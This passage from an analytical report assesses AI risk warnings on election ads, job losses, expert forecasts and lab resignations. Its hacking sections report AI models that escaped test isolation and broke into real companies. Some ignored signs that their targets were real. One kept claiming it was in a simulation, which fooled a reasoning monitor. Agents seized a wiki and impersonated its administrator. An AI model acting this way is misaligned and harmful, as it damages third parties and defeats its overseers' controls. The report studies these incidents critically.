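where the factor of two is there because each switched vote leaves one side and joins the other. That could decide a very close race. Real chatbots would probably have a smaller effect, since most people ask them factual questions, such as when to vote, and the companies don't openly build them to favor a candidate.

Campaigns used AI much more heavily in 2026 than in 2024, but mainly to make advertisements. By late October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 289 AI-generated advertisements and more than $187 million spent on them. Spending in the 2024 election was under $50,000, according to Wright's *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (2026). About 90% of the 2026 money came from the Republican side. The Wesleyan team finds these advertisements through news stories, disclaimers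 and its own monitoring for deepfakes, and its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) describes the total as surely an undercount. Labels would have missed most of them, since more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

AI advertisements don't seem to have changed election results. Javaid (2026) noted in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, a Democrat who was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won a Senate seat in Texas. Wright lists several candidates who benefited from AI advertisements and lost, and concludes that the advertisements failed. This is weak evidence, because Democrats did well across the country and the losing candidates might have lost by more without AI. A fair test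 would compare similar districts, or show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters.

People also spread many false stories with little help from technology. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes large numbers of posts alleging election fraud, which subsided after Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results. His statement seems to have affected these rumors more than any feature of the software did. Experts who spoke to CNA for *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust, which election results don't measure.

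### Hacking warnings and Claude Mythos Preview

Early warnings about hacking and loss of control came from government and academia as well as the labs. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" over the next two years. It thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 and would at first require expertise and money. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), mostly academics, warned in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* that humanity might "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", but gave no date. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, Amodei guessed that sometime between 2025 and 2028, models could greatly strengthen state-level attackers or come close to surviving and copying themselves without human help.

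The prediction about state attackers came true early in his predicted range, at least in a limited form. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence others could check, and some doubted that a capable state would rely on a closely watched American product.

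The most disputed hacking warning came five months later. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to a dozen launch partners through a $100 million program called Project Glasswing, according to Starry Hope's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing*. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that the model had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during a test and then posted details of how it did so.

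In *Anthropic's Mythos*, Trent calls the announcement "textbook hype engineering" meant to draw attention to every Claude model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, compares the decision with GPT-2 and concludes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". Project Glasswing is consistent with either view, because large technology companies can repair the software that most people use and are also the customers an AI lab most wants.

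The warning about Mythos Preview differs from the one about GPT-2 in its evidence, because outsiders could test it directly. Testers can see whether a break-in succeeds, whereas nobody in 2019 had a good way to measure whether a language model would corrupt public debate. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, cites an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks. CMS accepts that there could be some truth in the charge that the warning was made for publicity, but thinks ignoring the warning would be "naïve and dangerous".

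In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was roughly what Anthropic had said such models could do, so the warning about their ability was accurate. The claim about the consequences of an unrestricted release remains untested.

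### Models that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed.

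| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
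| Internal research model | Broke into a company unrelated to the exercise | Stopped |

Other labs had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The reports came close together partly because each disclosure prompted other companies to look, so their timing doesn't prove that the behavior began that summer. In the earliest Anthropic incident, a model broke into a real system in January 2026, three months before the Mythos announcement. Anthropic still didn't know about the break-in when critics were debating whether its warning was marketing.

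Some analysts again suspected marketing, which the later disclosures make hard to believe. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Chirag Mehta's parody of the July disclosure, in which Anthropic boasts of being better than OpenAI because it "got 3". But Meta's leaders had publicly doubted talk of extinction and had little reason to advertise a dangerous model, and the reports drew the attention of regulators in Washington and Brussels. Anthropic's account of its own incidents also became less flattering. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and judged the models misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks.

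A more serious objection is that the incidents resulted from bad containment. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argued that OpenAI's case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and that the same lesson applied to Anthropic's. McKerchar's employer, Sophos, sells security products, but the facts largely support him. Claude got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But bad containment doesn't explain every unauthorized action. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

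Six of the 141,006 test runs in the first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But few of those runs put a model in a situation where attacking a real system seemed to be the way to finish the task. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this to a real company.

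### Whether the earlier warnings were too mild

Britain's security agency was right to expect advanced uses no earlier than 2025. But it expected the danger to come from human attackers, and did not foresee that labs' own models would break into companies during safety tests. At the time there was little sign that they could. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that outside testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. Three years later, Claude models were working on a single attack for 10 to 34 hours.

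The most serious warnings have not come true as stated. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues feared systems that would pursue their own goals and resist correction. Anthropic found that its models had worked only on their assigned task and had not tried to conceal their actions or coordinate with other AI agents. The incidents therefore show that models can do serious damage while following instructions too single-mindedly, but they provide much less evidence about deliberate rebellion.

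The labs most clearly understated risk in their short-term assurances about their own products. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In July, the company had treated the models' written reasoning as a guide to what they believed, and it later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A critic who thinks lab staff overstate the risk of extinction can also think, without contradiction, that they understated how recklessly their current models would behave.

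### Jobs exposed to AI and jobs lost

Two estimates from March 2023 shaped the early debate about employment. Briggs and Kodnani (2023), of the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania calculated in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half.

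Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment. Eloundou and colleagues call a task exposed if AI could halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. For someone with a tenth of their tasks exposed, the saving is

0.10 × 0.5 = 5% of working time

or two hours in a 40-hour week. The employer might use those hours to cut staff, to get more work done or to let people go home early. The Goldman figure adds up partial jobs in a similar way, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one full-time job. The BBC's headline was "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs", and people who repeated the number often dropped "equivalent" and treated exposure as loss. Briggs and Kodnani themselves expected AI to replace about 7% of American workers and to assist 63%, over roughly a decade of widespread use.

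In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He said "could" and gave no probability, but most readers would have understood him to mean that it was likely enough to plan for.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, well below his range. Hiring was weak, however, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. Even if all of them were in the United States, they would be about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals there in a typical month. For unemployment to reach 10%, about ten million more people would have to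 be out of work.

Company statements are a poor measure of AI's effect. An executive who has to cut costs after hiring too many people may credit AI because it sounds forward-looking, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertise. This omission matters most for Amodei's warning because a company can shrink its entry-level workforce by not replacing people who are promoted or leave. Goldman also finds that AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but that data-center construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend. Few junior designers will take those construction jobs, so total employment can hide a loss for one group.

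The best evidence that AI is already hurting young office workers' job prospects comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and the pattern remained in comparisons of workers within the same company. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) looked at the wider economy and found that the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it had after the arrival of earlier technologies such as the internet. Some of that change had begun before ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of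 the workforce.

A 13% relative decline is still far from half, and losing half of entry-level office jobs probably wouldn't be enough to cause the 10% to 20% unemployment in Amodei's warning. Suppose that 12 million Americans hold such jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by about 3.5 percentage points, to 7.5%. Reaching 10% to 20% would take heavy losses among experienced workers or in other kinds of work as well. At the end of 2026, the decline he predicted looks plausible for young office workers, but national figures don't yet show signs of unemployment on the scale he described. If AI research has accelerated as much as METR estimates, the labor market of 2026 may be a poor guide to 2029.

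### Why counts of harm cannot show what precautions prevented

Suppose that attackers make N attempts at some kind of harm and that precautions block a share b of them. The number of successful attacks is

H = N(1 − b)

Public databases usually include only successful attempts. Ten successes could mean 20 attempts, half of which failed, or 1,000 attempts, 99% of which failed. As with the year-2000 bug, researchers need other evidence to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution, such as records of blocked attempts or results from a place that didn't take the precautions.

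In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives from using ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 invented news stories. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reported that a Clemson University researcher said the articles had seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. OpenAI acted late but still cut the operation short. Fear of a backlash may have prevented other attempts in 2024. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims*, reported that campaigns had avoided AI for this reason but were becoming less reluctant. By November 2026 much of that reluctance had gone, and researchers still had no evidence that AI had decided a major race. This makes it less likely that restraint alone protected the 2024 elections, though some states had passed laws against election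 deepfakes by the 2026 midterms.

Precautions explain little of the low unemployment rate. Apart from a few union contracts, such as the one Hollywood screenwriters won in 2023, almost no precautions kept American employers from replacing office workers with AI. The main obstacles were the limits of the technology and the time companies need to reorganize. If mass job losses have not occurred by 2030 and precautions are still this rare, the people who warned of those losses won't be able to say that the warning prevented them.

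For hacking, engineers can estimate b without waiting for an attack. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on records of its incidents and found that Claude Fable 5's built-in filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. These tests measure how well a safeguard works against a known attack, but they can't measure N, the number of attacks that criminals and governments would have attempted in April 2026 if anyone could have paid to use Mythos Preview.

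## Surveys comparing lab staff with outside experts

Researchers can test whether lab staff have unusual expectations by asking people inside and outside the labs the same questions. If lab staff expect faster progress and worse outcomes than well-informed outsiders, either something about the labs distorts their judgment or they have better information. The most useful comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for forecasts about AI, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

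### The panel's forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Respondents forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

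The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was slightly earlier, 2047. Both years leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For the experts, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

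0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

and it reaches 50% only in about 2057, if the chance grows steadily between 2050 and 2065. The heads of the labs have mostly named dates before 2030. Their definitions differ from the panel's, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

The panel's predictions of AI's impact have risen since it began. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, respondents predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

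These averages follow the same people, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that questioning the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The forecasts here were noisy, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

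### Industry staff and other experts

The institute's summary of the eighth wave combines all the experts, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the professions for the first three waves. The panel then had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Each pair of professions was compared on 68 forecasts of AI progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the four groups largely expect the same future, which casts doubt on the popular belief that AI companies' employees expect much faster progress than economists do.

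However, the industry group is a poor stand-in for the labs. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. Suppose that a randomly chosen employee of those five companies would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen outsider 65% of the time, and that the other 56 industry members think just like outsiders. Then the industry group as a whole would expect faster progress only

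(20/76) × 65% + (56/76) × 50% ≈ 54%

of the time, and a survey of this size would usually miss the difference.

Lab staff were also less willing to take part. People at ten top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers extra weight to compensate, but weighting cannot correct for differences in belief between the lab staff who answered and those who didn't. People with ties to effective altruism, many of whom worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Giving their answers less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

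A separate survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found slightly more disagreement between professions, mostly about the economy. It questioned 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy specialists between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while the median for the two AI groups combined was 5.3%. These differences were small compared with the disagreements within each group. For example, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance that progress to 2030 would be slow ranged from 16.5% to 60%. Combining the industry and policy groups also hides any gap between them.

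### Whose short-term forecasts were closer

The panel's early forecasts suggest that outside experts have underestimated what AI can do. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model's score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the forecasting error.

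In the eighth wave, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. When the survey opened, the best figure was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his conclusion favours his own position, although he also judges his own forecasts too slow.

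If Todd is right, lab leaders predict new abilities too early but are still more accurate than most outsiders. That fits the theory that labs have better information about the near future. The same discount would move Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" from around the end of 2026 to somewhere between then and mid-2030. That would still be about twenty years before the panel's median for AGI. But nobody has tested the discount over such a long period.

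### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered far more people than the panel did. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results two years later. Small changes in the wording of questions greatly affected the answers.

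Some researchers predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Others predicted the same for every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the first included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the second followed questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap.

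The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when the survey named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when it named a year and asked for the probability. A journalist who compares an insider's quoted date with a survey average could therefore find a gap of more than a decade that comes from the wording.

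| Forecasters | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Digest respondents, winter 2024–25 | Machines can do every task | 2030 |

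Of these groups, the AI Digest respondents are closest in outlook to the labs' worried staff. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 90% of the respondents expected the milestone by 2040. They and some of the researchers were asked about nearly the same milestone, so wording explains little of the 17-year difference between their medians. But both groups chose to take part, and the surveys were more than a year apart.

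The researcher survey's age is a serious weakness. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that results from 2024 "should be out soon". The journal version still reports answers from 2023, before AI agents could do a programmer's work for hours at a time.

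Grace and colleagues received responses from only 15% of the researchers they contacted. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Just 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The survey therefore mostly records the views of AI researchers who have not studied the subject closely.

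### Estimates of extinction inside and outside the labs

Many researchers outside the labs also take the risk of extinction seriously. The median participant in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI able to do every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. 38% of participants gave at least 10%. On three questions that asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the medians were 5% or 10%. But 55% thought that people's concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

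Evan Hubinger's estimate, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, looks similar to these figures but is much more pessimistic because of its deadline. An estimate of this kind combines two judgments:

chance of extinction within a decade = chance of AGI within a decade × chance that it then causes extinction in time

In principle, a person could reach Hubinger's estimate mainly by expecting AGI sooner than the panel does. The panel's median forecasts imply perhaps a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, and multiplying that by the researchers' 5% gives less than 1%. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within the decade at 90% would get 4.5% from the same 5%, and would need to raise the 5% only to 11% to reach Hubinger's figure. Over a third of the researchers already gave 10% or more, although their question had no deadline.

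The panel's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, suggests that timelines explain only part of the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the faster scenario, a straight line between the two figures gives about 2% by 2036. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times as high, for a much worse event. The experts still took AI risks seriously, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

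Hubinger's estimate is one senior safety researcher's opinion, so it can't establish what Anthropic's staff believe. He volunteered it, and his job is to study how AI could go wrong. Suppose that 100 people at a lab of 1,000 put the risk above 10%. If one in five of them speaks publicly, and only one in 50 of their colleagues does, the public hears from 20 worried people and 18 others, so a tenth of the staff accounts for more than half of those speaking. Owning shares in the lab or signing a confidentiality agreement could bias the sample the other way by keeping worried people quiet. To measure what staff believe, researchers would have to choose them at random, promise them anonymity and report how many refused. Even then, the average might be high because labs recruit people who are already worried, rather than because of what people learn there.

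### Why people signed the pause letter

Signatures on open letters are an even worse measure of p(doom) than quotations. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and received 37 contributions, including 21 from interviews. Most contributors did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

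People signed the letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their worries included false information, lost jobs, unhealthy attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious.

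Struckman and Kupiec admit their sample was very small and biased. They contacted only people with public email addresses and tried especially hard to reach signatories at their own university, MIT. People who signed with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. Few signatories worked at frontier labs, so the interviews are better evidence about how to read open letters than about opinion inside the labs.

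### Reported and measured speed-ups in coding

Lab staff's claims about their own work are easier to check than their fears. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold coding speed-up in April 2026, whereas METR's study had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. A task that takes eight hours without AI would take about two hours with a fourfold speed-up, but between 6.7 and 7.7 hours with the speed-up METR measured.

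| Estimate | Speed-up | Time for an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| METR, low | 1.04 | 7.7 hours |
| METR, high | 1.2 | 6.7 hours |
| Anthropic staff | 4 | 2 hours |

There are good reasons to distrust the staff's figure. Workers rarely do the same job both ways, so they have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. In an earlier METR trial, which ended in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. People may also count work that they would never have done by hand. An engineer who needs one chart and uses AI to make four has produced four times as much but has not finished the original job any sooner.

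METR's figure is probably too low, as METR noted, because people who benefit greatly from AI are reluctant to join a trial that makes them do some of their work without it. Suppose AI makes half of all programmers 1.1 times as fast and the other half three times as fast. The average speed-up (the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios) is about 1.8. If four-fifths of the second group decline to join, the trial measures only 1.3. Selection on that scale could hide a large benefit, but it would not reduce a fourfold speed-up to 1.2. Anthropic's staff also did different work from METR's participants and had newer models.

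The staff's estimate tells researchers how useful employees think AI is, and a rising estimate suggests growing usefulness if the bias stays about the same. METR's trial shows what AI did for the particular people and tasks in it. Neither measures how fast a lab is improving its models, which also depends on experiments, computing power and decisions about what to build. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up in the company's overall progress, came closer to that question. If coding were 55% of the work and nothing else became faster, a fourfold speed-up in coding would give

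1 / (0.45 + 0.55/4) ≈ 1.7

A coding speed-up of 1.2 would give only 1.1. The staff's April estimate is therefore compatible with the autumn finding, though the 1.7 figure is very uncertain. AI could also have reached it through a smaller coding speed-up combined with help on other research.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

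A lab that wanted to exaggerate AI's power would have had little reason to publish this. But a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help. The 88% figure measures how independently AI works, not how much time it saves. A programmer supervising several AI agents may finish much sooner even though every change needs some human attention.

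The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no measurement to explain the change from October. The newest models may have benefited more than those in the October report, or he may have been describing the same modest help more enthusiastically while rivals were announcing their own acceleration. The lab could settle this by giving some teams less access to AI for a few months and comparing their progress with that of other teams, but competition gives it a strong reason not to.

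## News and social media coverage of lab warnings

Most people learn what lab staff think about AI from news stories and social media, where one employee can reach more people than any survey. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the clearest example of how a warning spreads and changes meaning as other people repeat it.

### Coxon's resignation, day by day

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic four months before he quit. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he gave The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting anything himself.

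On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time, Coxon published seven posts on X. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt, but he gave no probability of his own. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but kept racing because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities.

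Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also quoted his admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

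On Wednesday, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. By then he had a Wikipedia article, and senators from both parties were responding. About 36 hours after the resignation, Axios counted 142 million views.

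By Thursday, Coxon had discussed human extinction with CNN's Anderson Cooper, and the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. The blogger paddo (2026) reported in *I Agree With Jacob* that the count had reached 169 million by Sunday. By then, Dario Amodei, who heads the company Coxon had just denounced, had said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

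### Why this warning spread further than earlier ones

Other lab employees had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's audience with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team seven months before Coxon resigned.

| Person | Date | Warning | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
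| Sharma | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Labs are "gambling with our lives" | 142 million in about 36 hours |

These figures are view counts, and one person can account for several views. An Associated Press story, which Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), nevertheless said the posts had reached more than 100 million people. Most views are also brief. Hubinger's reply, as reproduced by Marcus, shows 37.2 million views and 54,600 likes, or about one like for every 680 views.

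Coxon told WIRED that his warning got attention because it came after several AI models had escaped from test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins in July, and more cases had emerged since. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They imitated an administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Moody thinks the word "rogue" attracts clicks and obscures what happened, but he treats the incidents as serious.

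Readers in September therefore had evidence that Sharma's readers in February did not, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In July, after the OpenAI escape, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who had far more authority than Coxon, yet Lichtenberg counts the letter among the warnings that attracted less attention.

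Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry, above all because of data centers. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, at least 71% of respondents in Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls opposed a data center in their own area, which made data centers less popular than nuclear plants. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% objected to building data centers rapidly.

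This could explain why Leike's warning in 2024 did not spread as far. It explains Sharma's small audience less well, because he resigned just as opinion was turning. Opposition grew over the next seven months, but not a hundredfold. The polls also do not show whether the people who shared Coxon's posts opposed data centers. Researchers could test this by comparing how widely the posts spread in places with and without a disputed project.

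The publicity then attracted more publicity, as in an availability cascade. Wikipedia requires significant news coverage for notability, a standard Coxon met overnight. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that uses news reports to track AI incidents and hazards, so using the number of entries to measure harm would count a warning as an accident. Sceptical views also spread through recommendations. For example, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* sent its readers to Marcus's rebuttal.

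Chance can decide which of several similar messages spreads widely. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) demonstrated this with about 14,000 people who could download songs by unknown bands. Some chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The rest were in eight separate groups, and each person saw the download counts from their own group. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but it was hard to predict how well the others would do.

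A simple calculation shows why large differences in reach can have small causes. Suppose that 100,000 people see a post directly and that each view leads, on average, to r further views. The total is

total views = 100,000 / (1 − r)

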